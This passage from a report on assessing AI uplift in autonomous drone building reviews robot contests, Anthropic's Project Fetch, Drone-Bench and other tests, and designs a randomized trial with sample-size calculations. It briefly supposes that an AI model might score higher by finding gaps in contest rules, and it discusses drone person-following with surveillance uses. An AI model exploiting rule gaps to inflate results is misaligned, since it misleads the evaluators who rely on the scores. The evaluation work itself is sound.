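where g is the acceleration of gravity and r the ratio of thrust to weight. This gives about 1 g for the older drone and 6.9 g for the newer one. The top speed in a bend rises with the square root of this acceleration, so the newer drone could take the same bend about 2.7 times as fast. The calculation ignores air drag, and MAVLab needed much better software to use the extra power, but hardware alone made most of the threefold increase possible.

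A field can also improve quickly without any new aid. Behnke recalls that no vehicle got very far in DARPA's first Grand Challenge for self-driving vehicles, in March 2004. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 213-kilometre desert course. The leading teams had driven hundreds of kilometres in similar terrain to test and calibrate their systems. If an AI coding assistant had appeared in 2004, many people would have credited it with this improvement.

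Teams also build on one another's software, and the rules usually don't address this. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (Serra, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) describes a European robot contest in November 2024 that awarded points for it. A step completed with another team's software, hardware or data was worth ten times the usual points, with three quarters going to the team that borrowed and one quarter to the developers. The organisers wanted to encourage sharing, and they recorded it. In most contests nobody does, so a higher score the following year may reflect published code, an AI model or both.

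Prizes also change how teams fly. Suppose a rival has already finished in 18 seconds, and a team can choose between a safe setting that always takes 20 seconds and a risky one that takes 16 seconds but crashes half the time. If only the winner receives $1 million, the team earns nothing with the safe setting and an average of $500,000 with the risky one. If the organisers paid $50,000 for every completed flight, the team would earn twice as much on average with the safe setting. The same software would therefore complete 50 or 100 percent of its flights, depending on the prize.

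The evidence from actual races fits this reasoning but does not prove it, because nobody knows how the teams would have flown with less at stake. *MonoRace* reports that MAVLab raced the human pilots using its network with the fastest lap, although it had safer ones. In the January 2026 championship match, the autonomous drone hit a gate in the deciding race after each side had won four, according to *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*.

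### The case for and against contests as benchmarks

Critics of robot contests also object that teams can win without the skill the organisers meant to test. *Robots Assembling Machines* (2019) reports that the winners of an earlier grasping contest stuck foam cubes to all the objects so that a robot too imprecise for the task could pick them up. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) describes a rescue contest in which teams could earn a higher score by detecting the same victim with several sensors. An operator could find a victim by camera and then point the heat and carbon dioxide sensors at the same place. According to *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions* (2021), a fixed set of tasks lets organisers compare teams and years, but teams tend to over-engineer their robots for exactly those tasks.

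An AI model may be good at finding gaps in the rules, so the group with AI could score higher without building better drones. Anderson and colleagues dealt with such gaps by adding up one robot's scores over eight events, including a sprint, an obstacle run and weight lifting, so that equipment for one event became a burden in the others.

The first argument for contests is that they are more independent than researchers' own tests. Behnke points out that researchers usually test their own robots, on tasks they chose, in the laboratory where they built them, and often publish a video of a single success. In a contest, outsiders set the task and keep the score, and every robot has to work at a given place and time. Failures are also hard to hide, which Anderson and colleagues count as a major advantage because negative results seldom appear in scientific papers. For example, DARPA (2026) announced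 that the best aircraft in its Lift Challenge carried 3.84 times its own weight, short of the goal of four times. DARPA still described the result as a success, but readers could see the shortfall.

These are good answers to doubts about whether a drone flew as well as its builders say. They are less complete on real conditions, because a racing hall is more realistic than a simulator but much tidier than a forest. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) notes that contests take robots out of the laboratory but still rely on structured scenarios that organisers can reproduce, to make comparisons fair.

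Contests also protect against a problem specific to AI models, whose training data may include a test and its answers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that the best protection is a new task that many independent teams attempt at the same time, with hidden test data. Nearly all of them worked for Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs such competitions, so they had an interest in this conclusion. They do report failures, including a Kaggle contest to detect artificial radio signals in which the file dates gave away the answers. The argument is strong for drones, because no model can have memorised a course that the organisers laid out the night before. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023) likewise lists withheld test data among the main tools of robot contests, because it stops teams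 from tailoring their software to the test.

Comparing teams within one event, rather than across years, also reduces the effect of better drones and shared code. Standard drones and a fixed number of scored flights would reduce it further, and publishing every flight would show how far a team's fastest run is from its usual performance. But these changes would not provide a comparison group or make the entrants representative of other people.

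A contest does provide good evidence of what the best teams can do, and an uplift trial could use it. If almost nobody in either group finishes the course, the organisers need to know whether the course is impossible or the participants were not yet able to build a drone for it. A championship drone that completes the same course would show that the course is possible.

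## How do today's tests of AI models on drone work compare?

The closest published precedent for a drone uplift trial is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), which used a robot dog. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Each team had a day in a warehouse to make the robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other had only the internet. The trial therefore had the comparison group that the races and DARPA programs lacked. Later tests came closer to drones, but AI models did the work alone, so those tests don't measure uplift.

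### Two teams and a beach ball

The teams first practiced steering the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar and write a program to drive it to the ball. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. Anthropic divided the work into eight tasks. The team with Claude completed seven and the other team six. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), an account of a second phase, reports that the team with Claude took a total of 181 minutes on four programming tasks that both teams completed, while the other team took 361. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

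Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the ratio of two to one depends partly on when they did so. If the hint led to the connection, giving it an hour later would have raised the ratio to about 2.3, and giving it an hour earlier would have lowered it to about 1.7.

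The team without Claude was faster at two tasks, writing the control program and tracking the robot's position. But its control program showed the driver only occasional still pictures, while the other team's showed live video, a difference that completion times don't measure. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects such as a controller that accepted commands in plain English.

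The trial had eight people, but each team produced one result, so statistically there were only two cases. If Claude had made no difference, the team with Claude would still have been faster half the time. The size of the gap between the teams is some further evidence, but nobody knows how much two such teams would normally differ. If the same eight people had worked alone, and all four with Claude had finished before any of the four without it, the evidence would have been stronger. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, so chance alone would produce that result only once in 70 trials. With three teams in each group, chance would produce the equivalent result once in 20 trials. However, one person working alone would probably have got less far in a day than a team.

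The choice of participants also matters, because they all used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it said this felt strange. Anthropic expects a smaller difference between teams of people less familiar with AI, because those with a model would need time to get used to it and those without one would not miss it. Participants on both teams also suspected that the team without Claude understood the robot's software library better. Nobody tested this, although it would affect what people could do if they later lost access to the model.

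### The same work without people

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It could not, and got stuck connecting to the robot. In the second phase, published in June 2026, Ilie and colleagues gave most of the same tasks to the newer Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Over three trials, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed. That is about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it.

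The model still could not make the robot fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. One of Anthropic's researchers, who had more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers, programmed this task successfully, so the task was possible with the equipment.

The two phases give times for people without AI, people using a 2025 model, and a 2026 model working alone, but not for people using the 2026 model. Ilie and colleagues think that non-experts now gain even more from AI than in 2025, which is plausible, since someone could hand over the whole job and wait ten minutes. But in Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the last task, where the model fails, we can't tell from testing the model alone whether the uplift would be large, small or zero.

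### Drone-Bench

In Project Pilot, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, chose a small drone and a locate-and-follow task. The drone had to find a particular person in an office and stay with them. According to Anthropic, this ability has legitimate uses, such as search and rescue, but is also open to abuse in surveillance. Andon Labs turned the task into a benchmark, Drone-Bench, in which AI agents write the drone's software. (Josh Holder's DroneBench, also from 2026, is a separate set of four simulated control tasks.)

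Drone-Bench scores five parts of the mission separately, in simulation: mapping the office from video, working out where the drone is, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. A model passes a part if its software does at least as well as a reference version by Andon Labs. The reference's developers were AI experts but not full-time roboticists. They worked with AI coding agents, although Anthropic sometimes calls the result the human baseline. The baseline cannot show what the same people would have achieved without AI, so the gap between it and a model's result doesn't measure uplift.

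Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models did better on every part of the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, passing four parts. It failed at mapping, where the best models reached about 47 percent of the baseline.

Andon Labs then tried Fable 5's software on the real drone. The software recognised and followed a person noticeably better than the reference software, but it could not fly the drone from one room to another. Errors in the map carried over into the position estimate and the route, and the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway. The separate scores made the cause easy to identify, unlike the pooled results of Fast Lightweight Autonomy.

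The passes in simulation need some care, because each model had ten runs at each part and the headline result counts the best one. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three parts. Suppose a model reaches the baseline on each part in half its runs, independently. Its chance of passing a given part at least once in ten runs is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9 percent

but its chance of passing all five parts in a single run is

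0.5⁵ = 3 percent

Such a model would almost certainly appear to have passed the whole benchmark, but it would almost always fail the mission. Unlike most of the races, Anthropic reports the average as well as the best run. It estimates that about six months after a model first manages something once, newer models do it consistently.

The mapping problem was soon solved. In September 2026, *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench and that it outperformed the AI-assisted humans on all five parts. Anthropic had predicted that success on the whole mission would suddenly come within reach once a model could map the office. GPT-6 Astra's scores fit that prediction, but a direct test would require a series of real flights between rooms, like the one Fable 5 failed.

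Another Andon Labs benchmark, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, also suggests that models have become better at understanding indoor spaces. Models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs each. A random drawing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result, and GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5. But the best model and the human were both far from a perfect plan, and a drone needs to know where the walls are as well as which rooms connect.

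### Models as pilots

Drone-Bench has models write software in advance, and the software then flies the drone. Other tests put the model itself in control. The difference matters because a model that writes good flight software may be too slow to fly the drone itself. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify a robot arm's exact movements but pauses for seconds at a time to think about the next one. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in a three-second pause. It could hover while the model thinks, but then it could hardly keep up with a person walking.

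*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* tested models that steer a drone directly from its camera images. Small open models navigated well, but they often failed to follow the required command format or to end the task correctly. Scoring only completed missions would hide the good navigation, while scoring only whether the drone reached its target would miss failures to end the task correctly. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) describes a rudimentary proof of concept in which Claude flew the drone, and argues that most decisions in flight must be made within milliseconds.

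Some drone benchmarks involve no flying. *UAVBench* (2025), which has a multiple-choice version, tested 32 models on generated flight scenarios. The models were strong at perception and reasoning about policy, and weaker at weighing ethics or limited resources. A model's good judgement about a scenario might help someone building a drone, but the score doesn't measure whether the model could help make the drone fly.

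### A journalist's drone

At the opposite extreme, one journalist, Matt Smith, worked with a real drone and no benchmark. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the months he spent working on an autonomous drone with AI chatbots. In late July the drone flew a programmed route by itself, but it climbed hundreds of feet, far higher than intended, and crashed on its return.

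Smith's attempt shows that an inexperienced person with AI, money and several months can get a drone to fly a route and still fail to land it. One attempt isn't enough to estimate how often others would get that far. Smith also hired human experts, and nobody made a similar attempt with the experts but without the chatbots, so the AI's contribution is unknown. The chatbots may have saved Smith months, or Smith may have been slower with them than with a good manual.

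### The seven questions

The table applies the seven questions from the opening section to the three tests with the most complete published results.

| Question | Project Fetch, 2025 | Project Fetch, 2026 | Drone-Bench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Program a robot dog to fetch a ball | The programming tasks from 2025 | Write software for a drone to find and follow a person |
| What was the platform? | The same type of robot dog for both teams | An off-the-shelf robot dog | A simulated drone, then a real one |
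| What did the builders know in advance? | Little about the robot; both teams could search the internet | The researcher's first prompt | Video of the office and a photo of the person |
| What counted as success? | Tasks completed, and time taken | Tasks completed, and time taken | Matching the reference software on each part |
| What was the human comparison? | A team without Claude | The two teams from 2025 | Software by people working with AI |
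| How many attempts were there? | One day for each of two teams | Three trials of one model | Ten simulated runs; no count of real flights |
| What did the organisers publish? | Results by task, the hint and the study's limits | Times by task and the failure to fetch | Best and average results by part, and a failed real flight |

Only the 2025 phase of Project Fetch randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, and it didn't involve a drone. Drone-Bench did, but it had no group working without AI. An assessment of uplift in autonomous flight would need to randomly assign people to do drone work with or without AI.

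The tests already share several features with the older programs. Both teams in Project Fetch had the same kind of robot, much as DARPA and A2RL issued standard drones. Drone-Bench repeats its simulated runs, as the Virtual competition of the Subterranean Challenge did. It is also partly independent of Anthropic, because Andon Labs ran the evaluation and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark, which makes it harder for Anthropic to tune a model to the test. But the two companies chose the task together and Anthropic published the results, so the evaluation is less independent than a race with an outside organiser.

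Project Fetch was less independent. Anthropic supplied the model, the participants and the organisers, who knew which team had Claude and decided when to help the team without it. This could have biased the result in either direction, though the hint they gave that team probably made Claude look less useful. Fast Lightweight Autonomy's three-camera rule left less room for such decisions.

None of the three tests changed its course the way DARPA moved obstacles and artifacts. Drone-Bench used a single office floor plan, so its scores can't show whether the software would work in another building. Newer robot benchmarks have dealt with this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test of ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only its own notes and code. It then attempts the task in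 ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

The biggest gap is in real flights. The published results of Fast Lightweight Autonomy and *MonoRace* include completion rates, whereas Anthropic describes what Fable 5's software did on the real drone but gives no completion rate. The conditions were also easier than in most of the older programs. Anthropic acknowledges that the drone flew slowly and indoors, with only a few people around. Project Fetch didn't test the hardest parts of an autonomy stack either. Ilie and colleagues note that none of its tasks required low-level control of the robot dog's movements. A robot dog can also stand still if it stops receiving commands, whereas a drone may fall.

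A test with a real car comes closer to keeping the kind of records that drone tests need. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had language models drive a Toyota Corolla through a course of cones while a person stood by to brake. Each model had up to three attempts, and the results page shows every attempt, including the failures. GPT-6 Astra covered 49 percent of the course on its first attempt and completed it on its second, in 5 minutes 22 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9, 10 and 45 percent in its three attempts.

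Readers can rank the models by their first attempt or their best. Each model made all its attempts on the same course in one continuous chat, so later attempts could draw on earlier mistakes. The first attempt therefore shows how a model handles an unfamiliar course, while the best also reflects learning and luck. GPT-6 Astra's successful drive averaged about 0.4 metres per second, slower than the winner of the first autonomous drone race in 2016.

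## Which parts could an uplift assessment borrow?

An uplift assessment could borrow most of the parts for a randomised drone trial from the DARPA programs and races, but nearly every part would need changing before it could be used to compare two groups of builders fairly. The design below is this report's own illustration, and nobody has run it. A small pilot study would have to check its assumptions about completion rates, prices and working time.

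### A flight across an unfamiliar hall

In the task, a small drone takes off in a 40-by-20-metre hall that its programmers have never seen, flies around obstacles to a marked point up to 30 metres away, signals its arrival, returns and lands. It has three minutes to do this without GPS, motion capture or human steering. The task is harmless because the drone carries nothing, does not look for people and cannot fly faster than 2 metres per second.

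The participants are 104 engineering students who can write code but have never programmed a drone. They work in 52 teams of two, and the organisers draw lots to choose the 26 that get an AI model. The organisers assign whole teams because a person with the model would share its advice with a partner who was supposed to work without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of assignment according to how such help can spread. Before the draw, everyone takes the same four-hour course in using AI models, as participants did in Hong and colleagues' biology trial. Without the course, the result would depend more on how many people in the AI group already knew how to use a model.

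Each team then has ten four-hour working sessions. Both groups may use search engines, manuals and any open-source software, including the published code of championship winners. The AI group also has one fixed version of an AI model, with its coding tools.

"Without AI" needs an exact definition. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so any control group has some technology and the uplift is always relative to it. The organisers should therefore publish a list of what the control group may use, and switch off AI suggestions in its code editors and search engines. The two groups work in separate rooms on the organisers' laptops. Afterwards the organisers offer an amnesty, as several of the experts recommended, so that participants can admit to having used AI without losing any pay. The organisers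 can then check whether leaving out the teams that admit it changes the result.

### What the contests supply

The trial borrows the idea of a common platform from Fast Lightweight Autonomy, where DARPA issued the frames and motors but let teams choose their sensors. The trial's organisers should issue complete drones, with cameras, a computer and a working flight controller. Otherwise the AI group might do better only because it picked a better camera. The teams write the state estimation, the planning and the program that connects them. The organisers also test every drone beforehand and assign the drones at random, so that a hardware fault like the camera interference in *MonoRace* is equally likely to affect either group.

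An assessment could also borrow equal mission files from the same program. Each file gives the distance and compass bearing to the marked point and a picture of the marker. The marker moves between flights, so the drone should receive its file only just before take-off. Teams get a sample file on the first day. The drone's manual needs as much care. In Project Fetch, Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, so a drone trial with a poor manual might mainly measure how well an AI model makes up for poor instructions. The organisers can avoid this by giving everyone a short piece of working code that connects to the drone and shows its camera image.

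For the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA kept its layouts hidden by isolating waiting teams and taking away their phones. The trial does not need such measures if every team submits its software before the first scored flight, because a leaked layout is then useless. The organisers draw up ten layouts in advance, and every team's drone flies each of them once, in random order. Teams in Fast Lightweight Autonomy also faced moved obstacles indoors, but they could change their software between attempts. With frozen software and the same ten layouts for everyone, neither group gets an easier course or can adapt its software to the layouts.

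External judging of whether a drone has arrived needs a smaller target. Norton and Yanco used three cameras to check whether a drone was within about 12 metres of its goal, but a circle of that radius would be wider than the hall. The trial allows an error of one metre at both the marked point and the landing pad. Ceiling cameras also record the distance, to distinguish a miss of 1.2 metres from a miss of 10. The drones are identified to the judges only by number, so the judges aren't told who has AI. The participants still know, and this may affect how hard they try.

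In the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA limited the number of reports each team could submit to discourage false positives. The trial needs a limit too, because its drone reports its arrival by flashing a light, and the software could otherwise flash it all the way across the hall and be right once. Only the first flash of each flight therefore counts. This is stricter than DARPA's limit, which left weak teams with many spare guesses.

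AlphaPilot and the AI Grand Prix used simulators to decide which teams would fly real drones. A trial cannot drop teams this way without biasing the comparison, so its simulator stage is only a safety check. The software must take off, hover and obey a stop command before it flies a real drone. If a team's software never passes, all of the team's scored flights count as failures.

An assessment could report simulator results as a separate outcome, but they should not replace flights. Zhang found large uplift on computer-based biology tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift in completed laboratory work. In drone racing, MAVLab's simulator predicted its drone's speed much better than its crashes.

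Giving each team a fixed number of drones encourages careful flying. At the AI Grand Prix's physical qualifier, each team had four drones and was eliminated if it lost them all. In the trial, each team has two for practice. If it wrecks both, it works in the simulator until the organisers return a repaired drone at the next session. For scored flights, the organisers supply tested drones from a shared pool, so a team that crashes loses only that flight.

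Finally, a human pilot flies the issued drone through each layout three times, using only the drone's video. The organisers publish all 30 results, which DARPA did not do for the pilot in Fast Lightweight Autonomy. If the pilot completes 29 of the 30 flights, the gaps are wide enough for the drone. Software may still be unable to navigate with the same sensors, so an experienced engineer should also program the drone to complete the course before the trial starts. The uplift calculation excludes both results.

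The trial leaves out several contest rules that would distort the comparison.

| Rejected rule | Where organisers used it | Problem in an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by fastest flight | A2RL, AI Grand Prix | Rewards luck and extra attempts |
| Counting only the best runs | AlphaPilot's simulator test, Subterranean Circuits | Rewards erratic software |
| New software between scored flights | Fast Lightweight Autonomy, A2RL | Mixes several systems in one result |
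| A human supervisor during the run | Subterranean Challenge | Mixes skill at supervising with skill at programming |
| Large prizes for the top teams | AlphaPilot, AI Grand Prix | Encourages risky flying |

Every team earns the same small bonus for each completed flight, instead of competing for prizes. A large bonus would make people try harder, but Paskov and colleagues note that it would also give the control group more reason to cheat.

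### Three outcomes

The main outcome is the completion rate over ten scored flights. A flight succeeds if the drone signals within a metre of the marked point and lands within a metre of its start, in under three minutes. Every crash is a failure. If the drone brushes an obstacle and flies on, the flight can still succeed, but the judges record the contact. The uplift is

average completion rate of the 26 teams with AI − average completion rate of the 26 teams without it

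A technician who doesn't know which group the team is in inspects the drone after each failure. If a part was faulty before take-off, the team repeats the flight. The organisers publish the result with and without these repeats, because it is often hard to tell whether a cable broke before a crash or during it.

Teams that drop out receive ten failures. Hong and colleagues likewise kept all 153 participants in their main analysis, although 25 left early or missed too many sessions. Counting dropouts as failures can exaggerate the uplift if people in the control group leave because they are disappointed not to have AI. The organisers should pay for attendance and also report the result for the teams that stayed.

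The second outcome is the working time to a first successful flight. After each four-hour session, every team makes one judged attempt on a practice layout, so the possible times run from 4 to 40 hours. A team that never succeeds counts as 40:

average time = (sum of each team's time to first success, or 40 hours if it had none) ÷ number of teams

Suppose two of three teams without AI succeed, after 24 and 32 hours, and all three teams with AI succeed, after 20, 28 and 36 hours. The successful teams average 28 hours in both groups, so AI appears to save no time. Counting the unsuccessful team's time as 40 hours gives averages of 32 hours without AI and 28 with it.

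Statisticians call this a restricted mean. Hong and colleagues used one and found that the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. When people left the study, the analysis included their time up to departure and treated the rest as unknown. This works if the people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. Teams that give up on a drone are probably struggling, so recording their time as 40 hours is safer.

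A first success can be lucky, so the second outcome measures only how soon a team has a system that can work. The completion rate measures how well the final system works.

For the third outcome, the same frozen software makes five flights on a changed course. Without telling the teams in advance, the organisers dim the lights, cover the floor with plain sheeting and add a doorway, all of which caused trouble for drones in Fast Lightweight Autonomy. Suppose the completion rate falls from 60 to 35 percent with AI and from 30 to 25 percent without it. The uplift would shrink from 30 percentage points to 10, which would suggest that AI had mostly helped teams write software for the conditions they expected.

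The organisers should register the completion rate as the main outcome before the trial begins.

### How many teams?

Suppose AI raises the completion rate from 30 to 60 percent. The organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, and they accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference if AI has no effect. If each team flew only once, the number of teams per group would be

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

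where p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.45. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. The result is 42 teams per group.

More flights per team reduce this number, but less than one might expect, because flights by the same software tend to succeed or fail together. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, which is the same one that reduced the effective number of Swift's races. If each team makes m flights, and r is the correlation between them, the number of teams per group is

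k = n × (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m

In education trials in the health professions, the correlation r typically lies between 0.01 and 0.10. It would probably be much higher for drones. For example, r would be 0.5 if 46 percent of the teams without AI each built a drone that completed 65 percent of its flights, and the other teams' drones never completed one. That is plausible for novices, though nobody has measured it. With r at 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

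| Scored flights per team | Teams needed per group | Scored flights per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 28 | 84 |
| 5 | 26 | 130 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |

k cannot fall below n × r, or 42 × 0.5 = 21, however many flights the teams make. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) recommends checking this limit before planning anything else. Its example is a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives per group. The researchers hoped to detect a rise in the breastfeeding rate from 40 to 50 percent, which would take 385 women per group if their results were independent. If the correlation is 0.005, the limit is about 2 teams per group, so 20 are plenty. If the correlation is 0.07, the limit is 27, and 20 teams could not reliably detect the rise even if each looked after thousands of women.

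The drone trial has 26 teams per group. The calculation for ten flights per team requires only 24, but *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises adding some clusters, which here are teams, when a trial has few of them. The changed course, with five flights per team, also needs 26 teams per group.

DARPA's last Phase 1 experiment in Fast Lightweight Autonomy had 303 flights, more than the 260 that each group makes on the main course in this design. But only three teams made them. If each team flew 101 times and the correlation was 0.5, the effective number of flights was

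303 ÷ (1 + 100 × 0.5) = 5.9

For estimating how well builders in general would do, the 303 flights by three teams were about as informative as six flights by six different teams. Three teams are also too few to divide into two groups. The flights did suit DARPA's purpose, which was to learn how well those three drones flew.

The trial's size, 104 people, is not unusual. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier biology studies with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants, and the median among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts was 110. But because participants work in pairs, the trial has only 52 cases. People working alone would provide more cases for the same pay, but they would probably make less progress in 40 hours.

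The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. With ten flights per team, a correlation of 0.2 would require 12 teams per group, while 0.8 would require 35. If AI raised the completion rate to 45 percent instead of 60, the trial would need 90 teams per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, 0.5 percent instead of 5, which would require 40 teams per group.

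The trial would also give only a rough estimate of the uplift. Even if the two groups completed exactly 60 and 30 percent of their flights, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 50 percentage points. That is enough to conclude that AI helped, but not to say whether it helped a little or a lot.

### Costs, objections and cheaper versions

Novices will wreck drones. If 55 percent of the 780 scored flights fail, and a quarter of the failures destroy a $300 drone, the organisers will lose about 107 drones, worth about $32,000. Crashes during practice will add to this. The speed limit reduces the damage, because a drone at 2 metres per second hits a wall with a hundredth of the energy it would have at 20. Propeller guards and nets reduce it further.

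The organisers could also have 30 teams per group make three scored flights each on the main course, which would replace 520 flights with 180. At these prices, they would save about $14,000 on drones, but paying another 16 people $20 an hour for 44 hours, including the AI course, would cost about as much. The main saving would be 34 hours in the hall, if each flight takes six minutes including preparation.

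Safety pilots are harder to cut back on. The full trial has 780 scored flights and up to 520 judged practice attempts, which would take 130 hours at six minutes each. During Project Fetch, according to Anthropic, a robot dog followed its instructions and charged towards one of the teams, and the event's organiser had to grab it and switch it off. Grabbing a flying drone would be dangerous. A netted hall with no people inside and an automatic cut-off at its edges would let one safety pilot at a time handle all the flights. But if a nervous pilot takes over too soon, a flight that would have succeeded counts as a failure. The organisers therefore need a written rule for when the pilot should take over, and the pilot must not know which group a drone belongs to.

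A worse problem is a course that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone completes. If AI doubled the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent, the trial would need about 240 teams per group to detect it, as it would for a rise from 90 to 95 percent. This can happen even with careful planning. Before the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only about 6 percent of all participants did. On the second day, Hong and colleagues had to add an easier pass mark to the first task so that more people could move on.

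The drone trial can mix easy and hard layouts in case teams are weaker or stronger than expected. Suppose four of the ten layouts are nearly empty, four have several obstacles and two are very cluttered. Teams without AI might complete 55, 20 and 0 percent of their flights on the three kinds, and teams with AI 90, 50 and 20 percent, for averages of 30 and 60 percent. If all the teams are weaker than expected, the easy layouts can still show a difference between the two groups, and if all are stronger, the cluttered ones can.

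Recording how far each drone gets would also help. The cameras can show whether it took off, crossed the middle of the hall, reached the marker and came back. Comparing the software's position estimate with the position the cameras measured would show how accurate the estimate was. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, scoring each part of the task separately made the cause of failure easy to find. A cheap first check is to have AI agents attempt the task before any people do, as one of Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested for uplift studies in general. The agents could expose loopholes in the rules, but their results are a poor guide to how well novices will do.

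AI models can change during a study. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in the last weeks of the trial. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches every team at the same time, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. The organisers should ask the developer for a version that stays fixed for the whole trial. If they can't get one, they can use a model with downloadable weights, which nobody else can alter. That model may be weaker than the best ones, so the trial could underestimate the uplift they provide.

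Even with a fixed model version, a newer model may be out by the time the results appear. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a cheaper test that researchers could repeat for every new model. People with AI would complete about 50 programming tasks that take an hour each on average, at a cost of roughly $10,000. If the tasks involved drone software, the test would show whether a new model was much more helpful than the last. But it compares people's times with estimates of how long they would need without AI, and those estimates could be badly wrong, so the test could help researchers decide when to repeat the full trial but could not replace it.

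Organisations that could not recruit 104 people could share the work. For example, five universities could each run ten or eleven teams with the same drones, mission files and layouts, and randomly assign teams separately at each site. This would be a small version of the shared task libraries that Paskov and colleagues' experts proposed. An organisation working alone could observe six teams closely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that there is no objective way to determine the best size for such a study, and that researchers need to watch participants directly. Watching six teams could show where people follow bad advice or misread a sensor, but not how large the uplift is.

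The last objection is that if the AI group does well, publishing its programs and conversations with the model would show others how to make a drone fly itself indoors. In *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a LessWrong discussion of Drone-Bench, one contributor accepts that such evaluations can be used for harm as well as good, but leans towards "better to know". This view supports running the trial, but not publishing everything from it.

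Publishing carries fairly little risk here, because MAVLab has already released the code of a much faster drone. The organisers can publish each team's results, the layouts, the rules and the statistical analysis, and show the programs and conversations only to researchers they have vetted. An outside board should decide what to publish before anyone knows the results. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. A drone trial funded by an AI developer would do better to keep the developer off the board.
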